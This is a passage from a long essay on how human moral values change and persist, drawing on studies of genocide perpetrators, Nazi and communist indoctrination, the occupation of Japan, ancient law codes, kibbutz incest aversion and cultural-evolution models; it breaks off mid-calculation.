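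It also complicates the idea of a moral circle. Killers disregard the suffering of some victims, who fall outside the circle. Other victims remain inside it as wrongdoers, and the killers want them to suffer for what they supposedly did.

### After the killing

Living through killing does not seem to destroy people's ability to care about others. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), a review by Michal Bauer and colleagues, covers nearly 20 studies from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to participate more in local groups and to behave more generously in experiments. Most of them were victims or witnesses. But in northern Uganda, young men whom a rebel army had abducted, and often forced to fight, later voted more than others and were more likely to become community leaders.

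Bauer and colleagues caution that the extra generosity may go mainly to people's own group. After wars in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had been children or young adults during the fighting shared more equally with members of their own group but not with outsiders. War seems to preserve or even strengthen concern for one's own side, and the organisers of a massacre appeal to that same concern.

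There is less evidence about whether perpetrators changed their minds. Browning cites a study which found that men who had volunteered for the SS went back to obeying the law after 1945. Many members of Battalion 101 stayed in the police. Their conduct recovered as fast as it had collapsed, which fits coercion, conformity or a new definition of the enemy better than a deep change in values. Attitudes changed much more slowly. A survey in the American zone of occupied Germany in December 1946 classed about 39 percent of people as antisemitic, and Nazi schooling had effects that lasted for decades. In Rwanda, prisoners who confessed could get shorter sentences, so their expressions of remorse are hard to interpret.

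These cases rule out genetic change even more firmly than the acceptance of gay couples does, but they are weaker evidence that people learned new values. What changed within weeks was mostly who held power, what people feared, what they could get away with, and whom they regarded as the enemy. The men of Maraba could have turned to murder in four days without learning new values if they already cared about their families, feared the rebels and did what their neighbours did.

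Culture was still essential, because none of those motives explains why the killers targeted Tutsi. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and often married each other. Straus describes how European colonisers made fixed races out of categories that had been more fluid. A Rwandan child had to learn from other people which neighbours were Tutsi and what Tutsi were supposed to have done.

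## Can a state deliberately change its people's values?

If children learn whom to despise from the adults around them, a government that runs the schools should be able to influence whom they despise. Several twentieth-century governments tried this on whole countries. Their programmes are the nearest thing to experiments on human values, because a birth date or a new border often decided who received the teaching, and people on either side of it had much the same genes. They were still bad experiments, because the same governments also started wars, jailed their opponents and wrecked or rebuilt economies, and any of these could have changed what people cared about.

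### Growing up under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German teachers taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum, not just in biology. Children had to join the Hitler Youth, where 45 of the official handbook's 105 pages were about race. One former member, Alfons Heck, recalled that he and other five- and six-year-olds swallowed their nationalist lessons "as naturally as our morning milk".

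Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects of Nazi indoctrination in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if the respondents gave a 6 or 7, on a scale from 1 to 7, to all three claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

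About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6 percent of people born in other decades. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the difference was 5.8 percentage points. The oldest people in the 1930s group were 15 when the regime fell, and the youngest were 6.

People born in the 1920s spent longer under Nazi teaching, yet only the women among them had an unusually high share of committed antisemites, and the group as a whole did not. Voigtländer and Voth argue that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. They support this by showing that places with more antisemitic activity had fewer surviving men of that age to survey. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that war deaths can badly distort a survey taken fifty years later.

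Nazi teaching worked best where it agreed with what local people already thought. Openly antisemitic parties had run for parliament between 1890 and 1912. Where their share of a district's vote had been ten percentage points higher, the share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s was about 4.4 points higher. Among people born earlier or later, it was about 0.4 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

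The effect was no larger in places with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members, so Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth groups produced most of it. They reach this conclusion by elimination, since schools taught the same doctrine everywhere, leaving no region without it for comparison. People born in the 1930s also had a childhood of air raids, hunger and missing fathers, but hardship alone wouldn't explain why the effect was so much larger in districts with an antisemitic past, unless people there were quicker to blame Jews for it.

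Even so, about nine in ten people who grew up under the regime were not committed antisemites by the time of the surveys, though nobody knows how many of them had held such views in 1945.

### Did denazification work?

After the war the occupying powers tried to reverse this teaching. The Americans made about 13 million people in their zone fill in a questionnaire about their past, dismissed Nazi officials and teachers, and replaced schoolbooks. Kater's *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960* describes the re-education of Germans as a long and tortuous process that combined this purge with political instruction in schools and universities.

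Meanwhile, pollsters for the American military government (OMGUS) asked Germans whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. The results appear in *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*, from German History in Documents and Images.

| Answer | November 1945 | July 1946 | August 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good idea badly carried out | 53% | 42% | 55% |
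| A bad idea | 41% | 48% | 35% |

After two years of occupation, slightly more people approved of the idea than at the start. Among those under 30, 68 percent approved. Papers Past's *German View of Nazi-ism*, a newspaper article from June 1949, reports that the number was still growing.

The question is a poor one, because someone who answered "good idea" may have been thinking of full employment rather than murder. But the interviewers worked for the occupiers, so anyone who wanted to please them would have given the other answer. Nazi opinions outlasted the flags and uniforms, which had disappeared from the streets within days of the surrender.

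West German opinion did eventually change. Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963) reported that when people were asked in 1959 what made them proud of their country, only 7 percent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85 percent of Americans. David Conradt's *Changing German Political Culture* (1980) put the German figure at 31 percent by 1978. The Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off. In 1951, 2 percent chose the present and more than 40 percent chose the Nazi years before the war. By 1970, 81 percent chose the present.

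Generational turnover can explain less than half of that last change. Roughly a third of adults in 1970 had been too young to be polled in 1951. If all of them had chosen the present and no one older had changed their mind, the share choosing the present would have been about 35 percent. The other 46 points must have come from older adults who changed their answer. In the first years, turnover worked against the change, because the youngest adults were the most attached to Nazism.

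Prosperity fits the timing better than denazification does, since average incomes about doubled in the 1950s, after the purges had ended. It could by itself explain the answers to the Allensbach question, because people can prefer being well off without caring about free elections. Pride in institutions is harder to explain this way, because it was much higher in 1978, after the recession of the mid-1970s, than in 1959. Conradt thought that by then West Germans supported democracy for its own sake and not only for its benefits. He may be right, but West Germans grew richer over the same thirty years in which they voted in free elections, so nobody can separate the two effects. Denazification may also have helped in a way that polls don't measure, by keeping Nazis from organising while the new institutions were becoming established.

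Germans could come to like democracy without giving up older prejudices. Those born in the 1930s lived nearly their whole adult lives in democratic West Germany or communist East Germany, yet they were still unusually antisemitic around 2000.

### East and West after 1990

The division of Germany separated people who had shared a country, a language and a welfare system until 1945. When it ended in 1990, East Germans came under West German law almost immediately. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans using a large household survey from 1997 and 2002. Interviewers had asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

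In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that only or mostly the state should be responsible for people's financial security in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived longer under communism. It had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations (20 to 40 years) to close.

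The survey repeated the questions in 2017, and by then the change had almost stopped. On support for the sick, the gap fell only from 11.3 points in 2002 to 9.8 in 2017, or a tenth of a point a year. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to disappear. Drawing a straight line through two surveys can't reliably predict change a century ahead, but the earlier estimate used the same method over only five years.

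Most of the convergence after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap between East and West Germans did not narrow by a statistically significant amount between 2002 and 2017. Adults seem to have adjusted somewhat in the first decade or so and then kept their views.

The gap between East and West Germans has two other possible explanations. The first is that emigration may have left a more pro-state population behind, even if communism persuaded nobody. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked socialism had the most reason to go. But emigration doesn't readily explain why older East Germans were more pro-state than younger ones, when older West Germans were less so. The second is that high unemployment in the East after 1990 gave people there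 more need of the state. Allowing for regional unemployment shrinks the estimated gap in 1997 by only a quarter to a third.

The surviving difference is less clearly one of terminal values. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes the suggestion that communism taught people that "the state is essential to individual well being". That is a belief about how to achieve well-being, and West Germans also want to be secure in old age.

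The East German government had a greater effect on religion. It pressed teenagers to take a secular oath in place of confirmation, and young people who stayed active in a church risked losing a university place. Church membership fell from about nine in ten East Germans around 1950 to about three in ten by 1989. It did not recover after the pressure ended, although many people should have come back if they had only been complying. By then, most parents had no faith to pass on to their children.

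### What changed in Japan

The American-led occupation of Japan, from 1945 to 1952, attempted a broader change. Its officials drafted a constitution that turned the emperor from a sacred sovereign into a symbol, renounced war and gave women equal rights. They suspended the school morals lessons that had taught loyalty to the emperor, and pupils inked out militarist passages in their textbooks. A new civil code, which took effect in 1948, abolished the legal household, whose head could refuse consent to marriages and whose property normally passed to the eldest son.

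According to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Surveys on the Japanese National Character*, researchers have asked Japanese adults many of the same questions roughly every five years since 1953, in face-to-face interviews with 2,254 to 6,400 people. Over the first forty years, some attitudes changed greatly and others hardly at all.

| Attitude | Early survey | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Would adopt a child to continue the family line | 73% (1953) | 22% |
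| Better to leave matters to good political leaders than to discuss them | 43% (1953) | 24% |
| Women who would rather be reborn as a woman than as a man | 27% (1958) | 65% |
| Filial piety is among the most important values | 61% (1963) | 69% |
| Prefers a demanding boss who looks after staff personally to one who keeps to the rules | 85% (1953) | 82% |

Five years after the legal household was abolished, nearly three-quarters of people still wanted to continue the family line, if necessary by adopting an heir. That wish became less common over the following decades, as families left farms for city flats and came to rely on pensions in old age. The new law may have started the change or only removed an obstacle to it. Since the first survey took place after the occupation had ended, nobody knows how much people's views had already changed by 1953.

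Respect for parents and a liking for fatherly bosses survived, although both had been part of the old moral teaching. Attachment to the country survived too. The Japan Times' *Poll on national character finds love of Japan is increasing* (2014) reports that 83 percent of people would choose to be reborn in Japan, up from 77 percent five years earlier.

The emperor is a more complicated case. Aramaki, Murata and Yoshizawa (2019) report that in a separate series of surveys by the broadcaster NHK, 41 percent of people said they respected him, the highest figure in 45 years. But that emperor was Akihito, who was known for visiting disaster victims and was about to abdicate. Respecting him is very different from being ready to die for a divine ruler, though polls taken a lifetime apart could record both attitudes as "respect".

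### China's attempt to erase a class

The Chinese Communist Party went further than any of these governments. In the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, it took the property of landlords and rich peasants, killed many of them, and gave every family a class label that children inherited. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, young Red Guards attacked the "four olds": old ideas, culture, customs and habits. They burned family genealogies and wrecked the temple and cemetery of Confucius. Universities held no entrance exams for more than a decade, and the state sent some 17 million young people from the cities to work in the countryside.

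Some children put the state's message above their families. A few years of teaching led a teenager named Zhang Hongbing to denounce his mother in 1970 for criticising Mao Zedong, and the authorities executed her. He no longer held those beliefs by 2013, when he apologised publicly.

*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) examines what became of the families the party had tried to bring down. Because of the campaigns, the children of the old elite lost most of their advantages in wealth and schooling, but the grandchildren regained them. They earn about 16 percent more than people whose grandparents were not in the elite, and have completed over 11 percent more years of schooling. They are also more individualistic, more favourable to markets, less bothered by inequality and more likely to think that hard work brings success.

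The family is the obvious channel, since the state had confiscated the land and closed the schools. But the result is weaker evidence that families passed on values than that they passed on status. People with higher incomes tend to like markets whatever their background, so the grandchildren's success may have shaped their opinions rather than the reverse. Surviving family networks could have helped them find good jobs. Genes are also harder to rule out here than in the other programmes described, because the study compares families rather than birth years or regions.

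### Changing only the textbook

China's reform of its high school politics textbooks was a gentler programme and provides a much cleaner test. The government designed the new books to shape students' outlook, and provinces introduced them in different years between 2004 and 2010. Only students just starting high school received them, so two students a year apart in the same province could study different books while living through the same events.

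Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared the change between neighbouring year groups in provinces that switched with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. Suppose trust in officials is 50 percent among a province's last students with the old book and 60 percent among its first with the new one. In a province that kept its book, trust rises from 48 to 51 percent between the same two years. The estimated effect of the book is then:

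(60 − 50) − (51 − 48) = 7 percentage points

The new books changed several attitudes in the direction the government wanted. Students who had studied them trusted officials more, thought bribery was rarer and less effective, and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. In the raw data, the share of students who rated their trust in local government 4 out of 5 rose by nearly 12 percentage points.

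Other lessons failed. The students did not feel significantly more Chinese or more united with ethnic minorities, and they became, if anything, less willing to put the environment before economic growth. They invested less in stocks and bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have worked with minority classmates.

Cantoni and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the students were repeating what they thought the authorities wanted to hear. About 65 percent of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower, an answer frightened people wouldn't give, and the effect was no larger among cautious students than among bold ones.

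The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates took part, although the response rate barely differed between those who had studied the old and new books. Students at an elite university were admitted partly because they learned their textbooks well, so the books may have affected them more than they would affect most people. But Peking University is unusually open to liberal opinions, which might have weakened the effect. The survey also reached students within about four years of leaving school, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

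The textbooks mostly changed beliefs about largely factual questions, such as how common bribery is and how democratic China is. Concern for the environment and sympathy with minorities are closer to things people value for their own sake, and the textbooks had no clear success in changing them. The scepticism about markets could be either a factual belief or a value.

### School against family

The textbook study isolates the message from everything else a government does, and it gives the least evidence of new values. Perhaps a book can tell students what the world is like, but changing what they want takes years of reward and imitation. That would fit the experiments on how rats and children come to want new things. Alternatively, historians and economists may be crediting the harsher programmes with changes that war, poverty and growth produced. The best evidence against this alternative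 is the antisemitism of people born in the 1930s, which closely followed the prejudices of the places where they went to school.

Parents influenced which lessons lasted. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) find evidence in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* that antisemitism passed from parent to child, so a child in a prejudiced town could have heard the same antisemitic ideas at home and in class. In reunified Germany, family influence worked against the new system. Among people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with an East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families, and perhaps also the old. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once researchers allowed for where the parents came from. However, the sample had fewer than 900 of these young people, and most of those born in the East had Eastern parents, so the two influences are hard to separate.

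Families don't always manage to pass on their values when the state opposes them, as the emptying of East German churches shows. Religion may be easier to suppress because it needs public acts, such as confirmation, which officials can see and punish, whereas a landlord's son could teach his daughter to study hard without anyone noticing. But Poland's communist government also put pressure on believers, and Poles stayed overwhelmingly Catholic, probably because the Church there was powerful and many people identified it with the nation.

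None of these programmes ran unchanged for even two full generations. The Nazis had twelve years and the occupation of Japan had seven. East Germany had four decades before its citizens brought the government down. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled longest, but it reversed much of its teaching. The new high school textbooks taught students more about Confucius, whose temple the Red Guards had wrecked less than forty years earlier.

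## Which moral judgments persist when cultures change?

Respect for parents outlasted the American occupation of Japan, and some Chinese families kept their faith in hard work through the Cultural Revolution. Values that survive a government's efforts to change them might not come from culture, though a few decades is a short test. Written law allows a much longer one, since people have been recording punishments for about four thousand years.

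### Rating the crimes of Eshnunna

In a 2020 test described in *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick showed people in the United States and India offences from two old legal codes, without the punishments. The codes were the Laws of Eshnunna, from a Mesopotamian city-state of about 3,800 years ago, and China's Tang Code, from about 1,400 years ago. The participants had no legal training. Some set a fine for each offence as if they were lawmakers, and others set a prison sentence. Offences that participants considered more serious tended to carry heavier punishments in the original codes. The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature* calls the match substantial but imperfect.

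Earlier research found similar agreement about modern crimes. Robinson and Kurzban's *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* reports that people of different backgrounds and cultures share intuitions about physical aggression, taking things without consent and cheating in a deal. But those people might have learned these intuitions from the same films and newspapers. That explanation is less likely for agreement with the laws of Eshnunna, because hardly anyone today has learned about them.

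The choice of offences probably made agreement easier. Sznycer and Patrick needed punishments on a single scale, so they used only the offences from Eshnunna that carried fines. This left out the crimes punished with death, including burglary at night and adultery by a wife, for which few Americans would execute anyone.

### What is an eye worth?

Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025), in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*, applied the method to injuries. They recruited 614 people in the United States and India and excluded those who had studied law or medicine at college or failed an attention check, which left 509. Each person answered one of seven questions about up to 39 losses, from a toe to the sight of both eyes. For example, one group said how hard life would be afterwards, and another said how much an employer should pay.

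Wee and colleagues compared the answers with payments in five legal codes. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The table shows the average correlation across the seven questions.

| Legal code | Americans' ratings | Indians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, about 600 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gotland, about 1220 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
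| Indiana, modern | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| South Korea, modern | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| United Arab Emirates, modern | 0.85 | 0.82 |

These figures stayed high when Wee and colleagues excluded easy comparisons such as one hand versus two. Agreement about individual fingers was less reliable. For example, King Æthelberht of Kent priced a little finger at 11 shillings, more than any other finger except the thumb.

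It is less clear that the agreement concerns values. The compensation people thought fair for losing a body part closely tracked their estimates of how hard life would be without it. They may price a leg above a toe simply because they know it is more useful. That is an instrumental value, which people anywhere could work out from having a body. The moral content is only the idea that whoever causes a loss should pay in proportion to it.

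### The same ranking with different victims

The ancient codes also set penalties by the victim's rank. In Eshnunna, a man who knew his ox was dangerous and failed to restrain it paid 40 shekels of silver if it gored a free man to death, but 15 if it killed a slave. The fine for biting off a free man's nose was 60 shekels. The 15 shekels for a slave's death probably went to the slave's owner, as payment for damaged property.

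Under Tang law, a master who killed an innocent slave faced a year of penal servitude or a fine of 20 *chin* of copper. Someone who beat a person to death in a brawl faced strangulation or a fine of 120 *chin*. A slave who killed a master by accident also faced strangulation. The modern participants thought killing an innocent slave was one of the serious crimes, a mismatch that Sznycer and Patrick acknowledge. They suggest that the mind combines universal principles with settings that people fill in from local information.

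A disagreement of that size can hide inside a high correlation. Suppose modern raters and Tang lawmakers each rank ten offences. The raters put killing a slave first and the lawmakers put it sixth, but they agree on the order of the other nine. Killing a slave is then five places out, and five other offences are each one place out. The standard formula for a rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

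The squared differences add to 25 + 5 = 30. With n = 10, the correlation is 1 − 180/990, or 0.82, about the same as the figures in the table. Two societies could therefore agree this closely even if one let masters kill slaves for a modest fine.

It helps to treat a penalty as the product of two judgments:

penalty = seriousness of the harm × standing of the victim

The evidence for stability mostly concerns how people rank harms. Abolition mainly changed whose suffering counted, since a Liverpool slave merchant already knew that killing was worse than theft. The moral circle can likewise grow or shrink while the ranking of harms stays the same.

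People also share some expectations about what a law must be like. *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* asked people in 11 countries whether there could be laws that punish acts committed before the law existed, or laws that nobody can understand. People tended to say that such laws couldn't exist, but also that some do. These expectations don't rule out slavery, since a clear law that applies only to future acts can still make a person someone's property.

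### Seven rules in sixty societies

Anthropologists' reports cover far more societies than surviving law codes do. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of living together. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting others' property.

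Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions. They found 962 cases in which a paragraph showed moral approval or disapproval of one of seven cooperative behaviors, and all but one showed approval. In the exception, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other paragraphs showed them respecting property. The paragraphs showed approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping kin in 47, and of dividing resources fairly in only 9. Curry and colleagues attribute the gaps to sparse records and their narrow definition of fairness.

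In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies, using software that counts morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words lets researchers cover many books, but it is a crude measure of what people thought of the behaviour those books describe.

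The result is good evidence against the claim that morality varies without limit, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems from the count of 961 out of 962. The study counted the phrase "property rights" alone as approval, and "bravery" is a word of praise, since people who disapprove of a risky act call it reckless. Curry and colleagues also recorded only whether a value was present. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, and that a duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places and gave way to group harmony in others.

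The seven rules also specify little about who benefits from them. Curry and colleagues mention that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slaveholder who demanded the return of a runaway was appealing to respect for property. "Helping your group" included going to war for it, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide also called on people to fight for their group.

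Critics of the study think its theory leaves out much of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom points to rules about sex and the treatment of corpses, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that moral rules can leave everyone worse off, and that people favour the version of fairness that suits them. In one experiment, a player who had done three times as much work as a partner thought it fairer to split the money by effort, while the partner thought an equal split was fairer.

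### How much do intentions matter?

Most people in Western countries consider it obvious that deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested how widely this view is shared. They told 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, stories in which someone stole, hit a person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. People in all ten societies took intentions into account to some degree, but intentions affected judgments most in Los Angeles and very little among villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

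Yasawans consider it improper to speculate about what other people are thinking. Rita McNamara and colleagues studied how this norm affects moral judgment in *Weighing outcome versus intent across societies* (2019). Without prompting, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After a task that had them think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Evidently they could weigh intentions, but the norm made them less inclined to. This finding is more specific than calling moral judgment "universal" or "cultural". It fits Sznycer and Patrick's view that people share mental mechanisms whose settings vary locally, although it doesn't show that the mechanisms are innate.

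### Do babies prefer helpers?

A judgment that appears before a child can talk is less likely to come from moral instruction. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to struggle as it climbed a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that babies are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

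Later attempts to repeat the study gave mixed results, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran it together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports usable data from 567 infants. Of those who watched the social version, 49 percent chose the helper. Of those who watched the same movements with a lifeless object, 56 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

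The hill study no longer supports the claim that moral evaluation is present at six months. The replication included about twenty times as many infants as the original experiment, and Hamlin helped to run it. However, the laboratories used videos instead of the live puppets that Hamlin and colleagues had used, and babies may pay less attention to a screen. Other experiments with different scenes have also found a preference for helpers. The preference could still develop after six months without anyone teaching it.

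### Children raised together

The incest taboo is the moral rule with the strongest case for an innate influence. The Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live together in early childhood usually feel no sexual interest in each other as adults. Natural selection could have favoured such an aversion, because the children of close relatives are more often sick and the people one grows up with are usually siblings.

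Studies of ordinary families can't show whether growing up together itself reduces sexual attraction, because brothers and sisters also learn that incest is forbidden. Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, came close to a natural experiment. For decades they raised unrelated children in small groups of the same age, who ate, washed and slept together in a children's house. No rule kept these children from marrying each other later. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

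Such marriages might be rare for other reasons. Women often marry men a few years older, and military service introduced young Israelis to many new people just as they were starting to look for partners. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised in kibbutzim for a 2009 study, many remembered being attracted to members of their group. They described pressure to keep the group united, which is a cultural explanation. But *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (2012), by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, found that the longer people had lived with peers of the other sex, the stronger their aversion to sex with them.

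A second case comes from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, especially if the girl had arrived before she was about three. Poverty and harsh treatment of adopted girls may explain part of the difference, but they don't readily explain why the girl's age on arrival mattered.

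Both cases are persuasive because the aversion appears where it serves no purpose. Nobody taught kibbutz children to regard their playmates as siblings, and Taiwanese parents wanted the marriages to succeed. Someone who had only learned the local rules would have had no reason to feel reluctant.

A moral rule requires more than a personal aversion. The anthropologist James Frazer objected in 1910 that nobody needs a law against something people don't want to do. Lieberman and Lobel's results suggest that people may turn their own disgust into a judgment of everyone else. People who had lived longer with their peers also thought it more wrong for others raised together to have sex.

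Culture can still override the aversion to incest. Census returns from Roman Egypt record roughly one marriage in six as between brother and sister, although one historian suspects that many of these husbands were adopted sons. Societies also disagree about marriage between cousins, which some forbid and others consider ideal.

### Adultery stays wrong

Most Americans continued to condemn extramarital sex between 1973 and 2018, even as they became more accepting of premarital sex and same-sex relations. In the General Social Survey, about 70 percent of respondents said extramarital sex was always wrong in 1973, and about three-quarters said so in 2018. Over the same period, the share who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex roughly doubled, to about 60 percent, and acceptance of same-sex relations rose nearly fivefold.

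The law can't explain why many Americans kept condemning adultery, because states had almost stopped prosecuting it, and New York repealed its law against it in 2024. A better explanation is that adultery usually breaks a promise and hurts someone, whereas sex between two unmarried adults need not do either. Many Americans seem to have stopped condemning sexual acts that have no victim but still condemn one that does.

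A moral judgment that is stable in one country may still differ between countries. The Pew Research Center found in 2013 that 84 percent of Americans considered affairs morally unacceptable, compared with 47 percent of the French. French people are presumably as capable of jealousy as Americans, so whether people consider affairs immoral must depend partly on something they learn.

The wrong that people call adultery has also changed. Eshnunna's lawmakers prescribed death for an unfaithful wife. From 1857 to 1923, an English husband could divorce his wife for adultery alone, while a wife also had to prove another offence, such as cruelty or desertion. A survey of husbands in either place might have recorded the same firm disapproval of adultery.

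### Can people inherit morality without inheriting it in their genes?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that a moral judgment's persistence is good evidence that it is innate. Reading feels automatic to adults and depends on specialised circuits in the brain, yet people invented it only about five thousand years ago and every child has to learn it. In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes argues that moral thinking may develop in a similar way, from general learning abilities.

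She distinguishes learning about other people from learning from them. A child who notices that her brother cries when she hits him learns something about him, but if she sees her mother recoil at a theft, she may adopt her mother's judgment of it, even if her mother wasn't trying to teach her. If values pass between people like this, groups whose values help them cooperate may grow, attract newcomers and be copied by their neighbours. A society that admired killing its own members would not have lasted. Values that nearly every surviving society shares could therefore be cultural, and some learning biases, such as a good memory for disgusting things, could help keep them stable.

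Similar problems can also lead people to similar answers even if they don't copy each other. Wee and colleagues point out that people agree about the relative value of cars and cleaning tools, although evolution can't have prepared anyone to judge either. They prefer the view that people have an evolved psychology for valuing body parts, but accept that general learning could produce the same ratings. They also consider a common cultural ancestor, but think it doesn't explain well why ordinary people agree with lawmakers. That objection is weaker for the three modern codes, because most countries' compensation schemes descend from European laws of the late nineteenth century, and people who live under a scheme can absorb its assumptions.

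A moral judgment found in many cultures could be innate, learned from earlier generations, or reinvented as a sensible response to a shared problem. More surveys of what people approve of can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict agreement. Cases in which a disposition appears where it serves no purpose are more useful. Kibbutz children were reluctant to marry each other even though nobody was passing on a rule against it and unrelated couples had no inbreeding to avoid, which counts against both learning and reinvention. There is no comparable evidence for rules about property or deference to superiors. These could be innate, but people could also reinvent them wherever there are things worth taking and people strong enough to punish disobedience.

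Researchers could also compare children who have had different amounts of access to moral talk. Many deaf children with hearing parents meet no fluent signer for years, and they tend to be late in understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. If Heyes is right, they should also be late in excusing someone who does harm by mistake, and should catch up once they join a signing community. If this tendency instead matures without being learned from others, they should excuse the person as soon as they understand that the harm was a mistake, even if they have been told little about blame.

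## What limits and steers the direction of moral change?

The moral changes of the past 250 years look less random than changes in clothing fashion, although values that people learn from one another could in principle change in any direction. One country after another abolished slavery, for example, and hardly any brought it back. Most people may learn, remember or pass on some ideas more readily than others, a tendency called a learning bias. If people everywhere have similar biases, these could steer moral change even where the content of people's values comes entirely from culture.

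### Ideas change as people pass them on

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed in 1996 that people rarely copy ideas exactly. They rebuild them from what they see and hear, and different people often change them in the same direction. A form that ideas drift towards in this way is called a cultural attractor.

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of colour words. A child learning the word "red" hears adults use it for many shades. Her colour vision makes one shade stand out, and she takes that as the truest red instead of averaging them all. Other children have much the same colour vision, so the word keeps its meaning even if no child copies it exactly. Vision gives less support to a word like "crimson", and people understand it in more varied ways.

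An attractor doesn't have to come from innate psychology. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gravity, for example, helps explain why dry stone walls look alike around the world, and attractors can appear and disappear over time. An attractor is only a pattern in what people end up with, so calling tolerance an attractor doesn't explain why people became tolerant. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers have used the term in four ways.

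### Two norms and a small bias

Suppose everyone in a society holds one of two norms. Norm A says that parents should beat disobedient children, and norm B says that they shouldn't. Children nearly always learn the norm of the adult who teaches them. But in each generation 2 percent of those taught A end up with B, and 1 percent of those taught B end up with A:

next share of B = B + 0.02 × (1 − B) − 0.01 × B

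B's share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at two-thirds. The starting point affects only how long this takes.

| Generation | B starts at 0% | B starts at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 91% |
| 50 | 52% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 68% |

The distance from two-thirds shrinks by 3 percent in each generation, so it takes about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years, to halve. A bias this weak could not have produced the changes of the past century if it acted only once per generation. With rates of 40 and 20 percent, the society would settle at the same point but cover 60 percent of the distance in one generation.

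In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a more general result about chains of people who each learn from the one before. Each learner begins with a prior, the probability they give to each possible norm before seeing any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule after watching someone act. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that all learners have the same prior, know how likely each norm is to produce each act, and adopt a norm with the probability they now give it. Far enough along the chain, the chance that a learner holds a norm equals its prior probability, whatever the first person believed.

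Suppose the prior for B is two-thirds, and people follow their own norm 80 percent of the time. Each learner sees a single act. Someone who sees an act that fits A then gives B a probability of 1/3, and someone who sees an act that fits B gives it 8/9. The chances of switching are:

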